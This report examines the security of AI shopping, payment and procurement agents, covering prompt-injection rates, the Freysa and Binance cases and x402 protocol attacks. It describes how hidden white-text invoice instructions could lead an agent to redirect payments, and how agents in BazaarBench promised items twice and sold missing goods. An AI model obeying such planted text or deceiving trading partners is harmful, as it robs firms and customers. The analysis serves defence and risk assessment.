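Models became more resistant to prompt injection during 2026. Anthropic reports that this was Opus 5's largest gain over Opus 4.8 in its tests of agent safety. But the rows measure different things, and the setting matters at least as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, far fewer than when the instructions came through a tool. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

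An attacker who fails can also try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 17.8%, the chance would be 95% after fifteen attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks presumably succeeded early in some scenarios, while in about a fifth of them all 200 attempts failed.

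When many agents read the same page, an average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works on one agent in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works on nearly every agent running the same model. The second case is much worse, because the attacker can test wordings in private and publish only the one that works. Such testing is cheap; Louck and colleagues spent $7.35 running 1,440 scenarios across eight models. Their test of Google's assistant looks more like the second case. Of four wordings, one succeeded in seven of twelve trials, another in eleven, and two in all twelve.

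Suppose a million agents read a page with a false claim that costs each victim $30. At Opus 5's rate of 1.2%, 12,000 people would overpay by a total of $360,000. But that rate is based on a single successful attack, and its confidence interval of 0.2% to 6.5% means there could be anywhere from 2,000 to 65,000 victims. If the shop found a wording that worked every time, all one million would overpay. However, few shops get a million visits from agents, and a marketplace that saw the false claim could take the page down. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk, which seems about right.

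### Fake shops and a persuadable agent

The clearest shopping case outside the laboratory involves a chatbot that only gave advice. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. Next bought it and took down its separate website, and fraudsters set up copies of it to catch customers still looking for the original. In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shopping questions, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

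A person still had to visit the fake shop and pay, but an agent with permission to buy could have done both. AP2's list of allowed payees might not have helped, because the agent drafts that list, and an agent that mistook the copy for the real shop would have included it. The fake site only had to look like a good answer, so the fraud needed no hidden commands.

Cryptocurrency gives agents direct control of money, and attackers can keep trying to persuade an agent to release it. In November 2024, the makers of an agent called Freysa gave it cryptocurrency, ordered it never to release the funds, and charged people to send it messages. Hundreds of messages failed before one player persuaded it to hand over about $47,000. The makers invited the attack as a game, so the case doesn't indicate how often such thefts happen, but it shows that an instruction never to pay is a weak safeguard if the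 same model also decides whether the instruction applies.

More people can now give agents this kind of access. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched Agent OS, which lets AI agents trade on customers' accounts. Agent OS has no built-in loss limits and leaves customers to set their own through subaccounts, according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026).

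### The Binance theft

Two months later, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance itself. The theft involved one of the exchange's internal AI tools but was not carried out through Agent OS, so there is some disagreement about whether it counts as an AI theft.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes the exchange's own investigation of the hack, which took months to prepare. In June, a member of the team that builds Binance's wallets, trying to install an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they offered another engineer a job at a fictitious company. The engineer downloaded a test assignment containing code that gave the hackers control of the engineer's computer.

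On October 20, the hackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). On October 29 they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five of the exchange's wallets in four minutes. Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets and promised to repay customers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

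The bait in June was an AI coding tool, but an advertisement for any other popular program could have worked. Landymore's headline therefore seems too strong in blaming employees who were "vibe coding", or having AI write their software. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) cites security experts who believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and win their trust. Both claims concern the attackers' AI, and neither shows that the theft depended on it. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) predicts that AI will soon magnify thefts like this one.

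Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the only new element was that the victim had AI. Otherwise, he said, the attack involved familiar elements, none of which "required a model": a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

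Segal's account fits the published timeline best. The AI tool helped the hackers get from one compromised computer to two more, which was an important step, but they had already deceived two people by then. They also did not need to deceive the tool the way a dishonest shop deceives a shopping agent, because an internal assistant that follows an employee's instructions may also follow those of whoever controls the employee's computer. The theft is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection, and better evidence that an AI tool with broad access inside a company helps an intruder reach more of the company's systems.

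### Whether people are harder to fool

The Binance hackers got in by fooling people, and the copies of Russell & Bromley's shop were meant to fool people too. This supports an argument for using agents. Before paying, a patient buyer would compare the shop's web address with the real one, look up the seller, check the price elsewhere and recheck the total. Few people do all that for a $40 purchase, but an agent could do it every time, without rushing to meet a midnight deadline.

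There is some evidence for this. Opus 5 checked with the merchant when product text claimed the cheaper item was gone, which many human shoppers would not bother to do. In tests by Louck and colleagues, AP2's payee list caught every redirected payment. Binance says its automated systems intercepted 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026 and protected $1.98 billion of users' money. But payee lists and fraud filters are ordinary software that people who pay without an agent can also have. Only the Opus 5 example involves an agent's own judgment, and most of the other models failed that test.

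Binance also says that simulated phishing exercises cut its phishing rate from 3.2% to 0.4%, figures in the same range as the injection rates for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. The two kinds of rate are barely comparable, because a phishing exercise typically sends an ordinary fake message once, while the injection tests use attacks that experts or other models have refined, sometimes with many attempts. The harm also differs, since somebody who clicks a bad link has not yet paid anyone.

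Neither Debi and colleagues nor Louck and colleagues tested their doctored product pages on human shoppers. A direct comparison would give people and agents the same requests and the same pages, with honest pages mixed in to measure ordinary mistakes. Whether people or agents were fooled more often would probably depend on the attack. A command hidden in a page's code would fool some agents but no people, because people would never see it. A lookalike web address should fool more people than agents, if the agents check addresses against a reliable list. A false claim that the cheaper shoe has gone out of production could easily fool both, since shops have long misled human customers about their stock.

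## Paying by stablecoin over the web: the x402 protocol

Besides buying from online shops, an agent may need to make much smaller purchases, such as a one-cent weather forecast, from websites where it has no account. Card fees would usually exceed a payment that small. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay by stablecoin instead. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer aims to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Nearly all x402 payments use a stablecoin called USDC, and most settle on Base or Solana, which are blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement).

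The x402 protocol is named after a code in HTTP, the rules that browsers and web servers use to communicate. Every reply from a server carries a code, such as 404 for a missing page. HTTP's designers reserved 402 for "Payment Required", but it went almost unused for decades because there was no standard way to make the payment.

### One payment, step by step

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, use the weather forecast as their example:

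1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price of 0.01 USDC, an address to pay and a deadline.
3. The agent signs an authorization and repeats the request with the authorization attached. The signed fields are the payer, the payee, the amount, the start and end of the period in which it is valid, and a nonce, which is a number that works only once.
4. The server forwards the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks signed payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator checks the signature, the deadline and the agent's balance.
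5. The server prepares the forecast.
6. The facilitator submits the authorization and pays the network fee. The USDC contract, a program on the blockchain that keeps the balances, moves the cent and marks the nonce as used.
7. The server sends the forecast.

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that steps 4 and 6 resemble the two stages of a card payment. But unlike a bank authorizing a card payment, the facilitator doesn't put a hold on the money. Its check shows only that the agent could have paid at that moment. After step 6 the payment is final, and any refund is up to the merchant.

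A payment that passes the check can still fail to settle if, in the meantime, the agent spends its balance elsewhere, the deadline passes, or another request uses up the nonce. Of the fifteen facilitators that Wang and colleagues tested, one accepted authorizations with three seconds left, and the others required only five to seven. A server that takes ten seconds to prepare its answer could easily miss such a deadline.

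A server can avoid most of these problems by waiting for settlement before it delivers, but the customer then has to wait too. Coinbase publishes software kits for merchants' servers, and one version for Flask, a Python web framework, delivered the goods right after the check, without waiting for settlement. None of the seven official Coinbase kits that Wang and colleagues examined could undo the server's work if settlement failed.

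A recorded payment can disappear if the blockchain discards its latest blocks. Li and colleagues simulated this, assuming a 5% chance of a discarded block. Servers that delivered immediately went unpaid up to 5.18% of the time. Waiting for twelve more blocks brought that close to zero, but raised the typical delay before a payment was final from 1.6 to 25.1 seconds. The researchers saw no discarded blocks on Base's public test network, so the 5.18% mostly reflects their assumption.

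### Getting more than one has paid for

Li and colleagues published their attacks in May 2026, the same month that Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) published theirs in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*. Both teams used their own accounts and tiny sums.

| Attack | Where they tested it | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a signature for one item to get another at the same price | The researchers' own merchant | Worked in 100 of 100 rounds | Ling and colleagues |
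| Send one payment in 20 requests at once | Coinbase's live facilitator | Two deliveries for one payment in 3 of 50 rounds | Ling and colleagues |
| Send one payment in 1,000 requests at once | A public service on a test network | Up to 248 deliveries for one payment | Li and colleagues |
| Start 50 AI requests on an allowance that cannot cover them | An AI service from the company Thirdweb, live | 97.76% of the value unpaid | Ling and colleagues |
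| Send requests faster than the facilitator settles them | The same AI service | 86.95% unpaid, and 100% when the limit blocked every settlement | Ling and colleagues |
| Submit another customer's signed payment first | A public service on a test network | The customer paid and got nothing | Li and colleagues |
| Request a paid page after a web cache has stored it | A local test server | 1,000 of 1,000 requests served free | Li and colleagues |

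The first attack works because the signature covers the payee and the amount but not the item. The merchant still receives the right amount, so the direct loss is small. However, a customer could use the attack to get an item the merchant had marked as sold out or restricted. In Coinbase's directory of x402 services, 331 of 868 hosts offered several items at the same price.

The allowance attack uses a variant of x402 for services whose cost is unknown in advance, such as an answer from an AI model. The agent signs an allowance, which is the most the merchant can take, and the merchant charges the actual cost once the answer is finished. Ling and colleagues set an allowance of one cent and sent fifty requests at once. Each request was checked against the same unspent allowance and passed. The service delivered about 4.7 cents' worth of text but collected only about a tenth of a cent. The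 variant is rare, with 39 services at eight merchants in the directory.

In the paid-but-denied attack, someone who can read the request in transit copies the signed authorization and submits it to the blockchain. The money still goes to the merchant, but the facilitator's attempt to submit it then fails because the nonce has already been used, so the server refuses the customer. The attacker gains nothing except the disruption.

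The 248 deliveries cost a tenth of a cent each, so the merchant would have lost only about 25 cents, which is much less alarming than the percentages in the table. But an attacker with a script could repeat the trick all day, and an AI service pays its own supplier for every answer it gives away.

Li and colleagues also attacked the step before payment, when an agent picks a service from a directory. In their simulated directory, three AI models chose a service with a specially written description about 70% of the time. Dishonest shops exploit the same weakness with their product pages.

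Ling and colleagues reported their four payment flaws to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. In March, x402's developers added a cache that blocks duplicate Solana payments for 120 seconds, but Ling and colleagues list no equivalent for Base. Li and colleagues also reported their findings to Coinbase but mention no fix.

Most of the defenses have fairly low overhead. Ling and colleagues built a server that accepts each nonce only once and collects payment in installments while it streams an answer. None of 500 attack attempts succeeded against it, and it added 28 milliseconds to a typical request. It does not prevent the substitution of one item for another, because that would require changing what the agent signs.

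### Pricing an answer when the reasoning is hidden

Some merchants resell answers from AI models that reason at length before they reply. The model's provider bills the merchant for that reasoning, but the customer sees only the reply. Ling and colleagues prove that a price based only on the visible reply cannot be both fair to honest customers and safe for the merchant.

Suppose a one-paragraph reply costs the merchant 1 cent if the model barely reasons, and 16 cents if a customer has worded the question to make it reason for a long time. Because the replies look the same, the merchant has to charge the same price for both. Charging 1 cent is fair to honest customers, but the merchant loses 15 cents on every trick question. Charging 16 cents prevents that loss but makes honest customers pay sixteen times what their replies cost. The best compromise is 4 cents, where honest customers pay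 four times the cost of their replies and attackers pay a quarter of the cost of theirs.

Suppose the same visible reply costs between C_min and C_max to produce, and its price is P. Honest customers overpay by a factor of P/C_min, and the attacker underpays by a factor of C_max/P. The product of these two factors is C_max/C_min, so at least one of them must be √(C_max/C_min) or more, whatever the price.

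Drawing on published research, Ling and colleagues put the ratio of hidden to visible text at between 1.2 and 14.3 for ten models. With those ratios, even the best price is wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 3.9 for somebody. They also give larger figures, from 35 to 3,213, but these include questions that make the visible reply longer, and a merchant who charges by length would be paid for that extra text. The larger figures fit merchants who charge a fixed price per question, which is the usual practice. Up to 2,835 services in the directory sell a variable amount of computing, almost all at a fixed price, typically one cent.

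A merchant can avoid the problem by charging for the reasoning, but customers then have to trust a count they can't see. Capping the reasoning limits the loss but doesn't solve the problem.

### A mandate the blockchain never reads

AP2 ties a payment to one cart with a shared hash, which the payment companies check. Aviv and colleagues leave the payment network out of their analysis because AP2 does not define it. For a stablecoin transfer, that network is a blockchain, and the USDC contract checks only the fields the wallet signed in step 3. None of those fields is reserved for the cart, the order or the facilitator.

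In November 2026, You and colleagues named this difference between the mandate and the wallet signature the "authority gap". They ran 31,800 trials on local copies of deployed contracts, testing twelve ways to authorize a payment against nine kinds of violation. The standard x402 method blocked seven of the nine. The other two succeeded in every trial. In one, a stranger submitted the payment, and in the other, a merchant that checked only the payee and amount credited the payment to the wrong order.

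You and colleagues also sampled 26,653 USDC authorizations redeemed on Base between May and November. At least 98.7% used a method that lets anyone holding the signature submit the payment. A thief who copies such a signature cannot change the payee or the amount, so this is less serious than a stolen card number. The thief can submit the payment early, as in the paid-but-denied attack, or hold it back for as long as it stays valid. Authorizations typically had about five minutes left before expiry when they were redeemed, though 0.6% had more than 30 days. The researchers measured exposure and did not look for actual thefts.

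The agent can easily bind the payment to an order by computing the nonce from the order's details, a calculation the merchant can repeat. Restricting who may submit the payment is harder. If the merchant has only an ordinary wallet and a separate facilitator submits the payment, the money has to pass through an additional contract that checks the facilitator and forwards the funds. In a test with the MetaMask wallet, the approval screen showed that contract's address instead of the merchant's, so adding this restriction makes it harder for a person to see whom they are paying.

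The additional contract also raises the network fee from $0.00072 to $0.00090, which matters when the median payment is $0.0055. Coinbase already has a payment system with both protections, but it accounted for only 0.5% of the sample.

### How much of the traffic is real

According to the May study by Ling and colleagues, x402 had carried about 130 million transactions by mid-May 2026. Monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and then fell. The total is hard to interpret. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorized USDC transfer, so counting all such transfers gives only an upper limit on x402 payments.

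*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the May study, gives a more careful count. On Base, it includes only transfers submitted by a known facilitator, and it reports 136.7 million payments between September 2025 and June 23, 2026. They were worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each on average. A looser method gave another 49.5 million payments on Solana.

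They then traced where the money on Base went:

| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paying itself, or money going around a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: between wallets that appear linked, for example by a common source of funds | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a party with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in two weeks and then stopped within two seconds of each other. Operators can generate such traffic for almost nothing because facilitators pay the network fees, and services with high payment counts place higher in public rankings. When the largest facilitator began charging per payment on January 1, 2026, volume fell sharply, though some operators were winding down around the same time. The internal payments are harder to judge because a company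 managing wallets for many real customers could produce the same pattern.

Only $187,861 can be shown to have gone from an unlinked payer to a service in Coinbase's directory. Excluding payments that are provably fictitious leaves at most $20.3 million. The size of the real market is between those figures, and even the higher one is tiny for a payment system.

Traffic may have recovered somewhat since. The Base count averaged about 145,500 payments a day from January to June. A study by You and colleagues sampled 6,000 of 12.8 million blocks between May and November. Scaling up that sample gives very roughly 250,000 x402 payments a day, but the data do not show how many were genuine.

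### One merchant's loss or a shared outage

Most of the attacks in the May studies harm one merchant at a time. An attacker could reuse a working script against every merchant that uses the same faulty code, but each merchant can stop its own losses by waiting for settlement or switching off the service. A failure at a facilitator can affect many merchants at once, because they depend on the same facilitator.

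Wang and colleagues tested fifteen facilitators that together handled 99% of x402 transactions. They drew up eight security rules, and every facilitator broke at least one. They found 31 vulnerabilities in all. Using their own test merchant, they confirmed at two facilitators that a customer could get goods without paying.

The worst flaw was at one of the busiest facilitators. Some customers pay from a wallet that does not exist on the blockchain yet, and the payment includes instructions to create it. This facilitator ran those instructions without checking them, so an attacker could have substituted an order to transfer the facilitator's own money. Wang and colleagues confirmed the flaw with a harmless transaction, and the facilitator began work on a fix. Coinbase also made changes in response to the study. The study does not disclose which facilitator had which flaw.

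All fifteen facilitators were also at high risk of an attack on the service itself. The attacker sends many payments that pass the facilitator's check but fail on the blockchain, and the facilitator pays a network fee for each. Once its fee money runs out, it can't settle payments for any of its merchants. The researchers did not try this on live facilitators, to avoid harming them. Failed transactions had cost facilitators only about $5,800 in the payments the researchers measured, so there is little sign that anyone has tried the attack on a large scale.

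Such an outage could stop much of x402. By May, three facilitators had handled about 71% of all transactions. In the later Base sample, You et al. attribute 92.5% of identified x402 payments to Coinbase's facilitator alone. A merchant could keep a second facilitator in reserve, and the standard x402 signature makes this easier because anyone may submit it. Binding each payment to a named facilitator would stop strangers from submitting it, but would also stop the reserve facilitator from doing so.

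x402 payments are fast, cannot be reversed and share a point of weakness, but so far little outside x402 depends on them. If Coinbase's facilitator failed for a day, most x402 payments on Base would probably stop, though judging by the count through June, many of them would have been between linked wallets.

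## Agents that buy and contract for firms

A firm's purchases are usually far larger than x402 payments, and other businesses often depend on them. A late flour delivery, for example, can close a bakery. Firms therefore tend to split purchasing among several people. Under a rule called separation of duties, nobody may both approve a payment and send it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and a colleague may notice an honest employee's mistake.

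An agent could take over some or all of the work at each stage of the purchasing cycle:

| Stage | What an agent can do | Human check it may replace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a supplier | Search, compare and contact suppliers | A buyer's judgment that the supplier is real and can deliver |
| Negotiating | Exchange offers and accept terms | A manager's approval of the price and terms |
| Ordering | Issue the purchase order | A budget holder's signature |
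| Matching the invoice | Compare the invoice with the order and the delivery | A clerk's query when something looks odd |
| Paying | Send the money | A second person who releases the payment |

Most of the named examples of firms using agents involve negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar services. Such systems usually come with approval rules and human sign-off. *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes an agent that handles most of the purchasing cycle, from comparing suppliers to routing payments. Neither source shows how many firms let one agent both approve a purchase and pay for it.

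### An invoice with hidden text

RUSI describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent settles routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

The same trick could work on a larger firm. Suppose a bakery buys 400 sacks of flour a month from a mill at $20 a sack. A thief who has broken into the mill's email sends the bakery the real $8,000 invoice with an added note, in white letters on a white background, saying that the mill has changed banks and that software should update its records. The table compares a bakery that keeps its checks separate with one that gives every step to a single agent.

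| Step | Bakery with separate checks | Bakery with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | Software extracts all the text, including the hidden part | The same |
| Three-way matching, which compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice | All three show 400 sacks for $8,000, so the invoice passes | The same |
| Bank details | The account differs from the one on file, so a clerk phones the mill | The agent obeys the hidden text and changes the file |
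| Approval | A manager waits for the result of the call | The agent approves, because the invoice matched |
| Payment | A third person pays the mill's old account | The agent pays the thief |
| Discovery | During the call | When the mill asks for its money, perhaps a month later |

Three-way matching doesn't catch the fraud in either bakery, because orders and delivery records don't normally include the supplier's bank details. It is good at catching invoices for goods nobody ordered and totals above the agreed price. The phone call stops the fraud if the clerk uses a number the bakery already had, but a number printed on the invoice may be the thief's.

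In the bakery with one agent, the agent has changed the supplier's file, so the $8,000 payment for next month's genuine invoice would also go to the thief. An employee who reviewed the records would find an invoice that the agent had matched, approved and paid on time.

The bakery could prevent this and still keep its agent. If its payment software pays only accounts on file, and the agent cannot edit the file, the hidden text does not affect where the money goes. RUSI similarly distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose who gets paid. The UK's reimbursement rules depend partly on that distinction.

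### What thieves already steal by email

Thieves already redirect invoice payments without using agents. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates the email account of a supplier, lawyer or manager and persuades someone to pay the wrong account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of this kind in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more that year. Losses from business email compromise were up from $2.77 billion in 2024 and $2.95 billion in 2023.

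These figures are the natural baseline for judging agents that pay invoices, but they do not yet show whether agents do better or worse than clerks. They include only losses that victims reported, and the FBI's list of crime types has no category for payments by a victim's own agent. The FBI also labels 22,364 complaints as AI-related, but that label refers to AI used in cybercrime.

Hidden text in an invoice, like hidden text on a product page, can mislead only software, but software can also check every detail without getting tired. Continuing to verify invoices by phone probably matters more than whether a person or an agent reads them.

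Attacks on AI agents may scale differently from attacks on staff. A thief who targets staff often has to learn who pays whom and when, but one who finds a hidden instruction that works on an invoice-reading product could send it to many of the firms that use the product.

A firm is also more likely to recover stolen money if it discovers the theft quickly. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 incidents of various kinds, and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. In April, a city government office in Oregon wired over $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had flagged the same account in a different fraud a month earlier, so the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank recalled it. The bakery that learned of its loss a month later would probably find it much harder to get its money back.

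### A second agent as the approver

A firm might try to restore separation of duties by having a second agent approve what the first one proposes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, offers some evidence on this. Claudius lost money in the first phase, when it used Claude Sonnet 3.7. For the second phase, which used Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a "CEO" agent under rules that required its approval for all financial decisions.

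Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. The CEO agent denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop was still giving money away in other forms. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents running on the same model and therefore sharing many blind spots.

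Neither agent objected when an employee proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January and settling the difference in cash. Another employee had to point out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. But Anthropic had not given Claudius a payment interface, so the agents could not spend the shop's money without a human to make the purchase.

The value of a second check depends on how often both checkers make the same mistake. Suppose each misses a proportion *p* of altered invoices, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ. The proportion that both miss is then p² + ρp(1 − p). If each misses 10% and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through. With a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing. Two clerks who trained together also share some habits, so their mistakes are correlated to some degree too. Project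 Vend gives no estimate of ρ, and its agents were judging requests from customers, not invoices. An approver built on a different model might do better, and persuasion doesn't work on a fixed rule about bank accounts.

A checklist did help Claudius. Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request, and its quotes became more realistic. The newer models also helped, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

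### Choosing among suppliers

Most of the evidence on how agents choose and bargain comes from simulated markets. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, agents for customers bought from agents for restaurants or building contractors. The markets had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, and each customer's agent was supposed to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's needs.

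Some businesses tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or injected commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although a strong injected command shifted some of Gemini's payments. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and injected commands often redirected all their payments to the manipulator.

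Even the models that resisted manipulation strongly favored the first offer they received. Across the models, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This figure doesn't measure money lost, since a buyer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But a supplier could win orders by replying quickly with a mediocre price. Firms often ask for three quotes partly to avoid this, and they could keep that protection by having ordinary software withhold all offers from the agent until three have arrived.

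These agents did worse when their search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The benefit to customers, meaning the value they received minus the price, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Developers have since replaced all of these proprietary models, so the percentages are out of date and a firm choosing an agent today would need to run the test again.

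### Bargaining over the price

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller who could make a product for 30 bargained with a buyer who could resell it for 60. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Each agent had instructions to reject any contract that would lose money.

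In the main experiment, the agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. But the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. For example, a buyer who could expect to sell 40 units might order 80 at 45 each, paying 3,600 for goods that would bring in about 2,400. Mid-tier models accepted such contracts in 0.6% of negotiations, and the strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, never did. Newer models have since replaced at least GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

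This suggests that firms can avoid most losing contracts by using a good model, but a firm that negotiates thousands of small contracts has a reason to choose a cheap one. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval layers that real systems have. For the weaker models, they recommend an automatic profit check, which would be simple to build where the firm knows its costs and likely sales.

A contract can be profitable for both sides and still favor one. When both agents used the same model, buyers received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If many suppliers adopted one model that tends to concede too much, they would all earn less, even without any agreement among their customers.

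People may not notice that their agent bargains badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees spent a week trading the employees' belongings. Each employee had a $100 budget, and the agents closed deals without asking for approval. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also did mixed runs, in which some people got Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same items, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a sizable difference when the median price was $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results. A firm that buys the same goods every month could compare prices more easily than someone selling a single item, such as a broken bicycle.

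Instructions had different effects in the two studies. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Project Deal. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience figures in the prompts, which stated how quickly a deal lost value with each round of bargaining, had the largest effect on how the two sides split the gains. These figures changed the agents' goals, while an instruction to be aggressive may change only their tone, which could explain the different results.

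### Promising the same goods twice

A human buyer might negotiate with two or three suppliers at once, but an agent can negotiate with dozens. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) finds that this lets a buyer concede less in each negotiation, because only one has to succeed. The risk is that more than one does. If five suppliers each have an independent 30% chance of accepting an offer, there is an 83% chance that at least one accepts and a 47% chance that two or more do. If the offers were binding, the firm would then have to buy the same goods more than once. *Parallelism or Concession?* recommends separating tentative offers from binding ones and enforcing price caps outside the language model.

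Sellers' agents make a similar mistake. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents for 30 days. It then ran them for another week with one of five models controlling 20 of the agents. All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions. Sales targets and deadlines made every model do this more often.

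When the researchers told agents to exploit other traders, the share of sellers' deals that went through even though the item was missing or misdescribed rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. For GPT-5.4, the share reached 55.5%. The agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling items they never had.

These were consumer markets, and the platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Many firms have inventory software that would catch a double sale. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, already had a successor when the study appeared. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that current models were somewhat resistant to obvious attempts to exploit a contract, but called for more tests with adaptive attackers and prompt injection.

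### When the deal binds the firm

A firm usually cannot escape a contract just because no employee read it. Ohio's electronic transactions law, which adopts a US uniform act, lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms (text as published by the legal database Trellis).

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, the subject of a United Nations General Assembly resolution in December 2024, takes a similar approach. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is treated as having taken an automated system's action. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system to take such actions. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

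Reed and colleagues note an exception if the other party knew, or should have realized, that the system was acting in a way its user did not intend. If the bakery's agent ordered 40,000 sacks of flour instead of the usual 400, the mill ought to ask whether that was a mistake, though an order for 500 would give it no reason to ask. It is less clear what the mill "should have realized" if its own agent accepted the order within a second and no person saw it.

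The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, also protects suppliers. An employee can bind a firm within the authority the firm gave, or within the authority the firm led others to believe the employee had. Software is not a legal person, so this law does not apply to it directly, but a court might reason by analogy. If the bakery privately limited its agent to $10,000 but had paid for $15,000 orders all year, the mill could reasonably assume that the next $15,000 order was authorized.

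According to PYMNTS, a supplier often cannot verify an agent's limits, or even that the agent belongs to the buyer it names. A signed mandate would help both sides, because the supplier could check the limit and could not later claim to have believed it was higher. Firms can also settle these questions in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May.

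### Why a bad contract keeps costing money

The thief who altered the invoice took $8,000 at a time, and a phone call from the mill would end the theft. If the bakery's agent instead signs a two-year contract for 400 sacks a month at $25 when the market price is $20, the bakery overpays by $2,000 a month, or $48,000 in total. If an auditor notices after a year, the bakery has lost $24,000 and must still buy from the mill at $25 for another year. Every invoice will pass three-way matching because it agrees with the contract.

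Small errors in recording a deal can also lead to disputes. Liang and Xu corrected the figures from four negotiations in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the price per unit as the total payment. In a real contract, a buyer that had agreed to pay $20 a sack for 400 sacks might insist that it owed only $20 in total.

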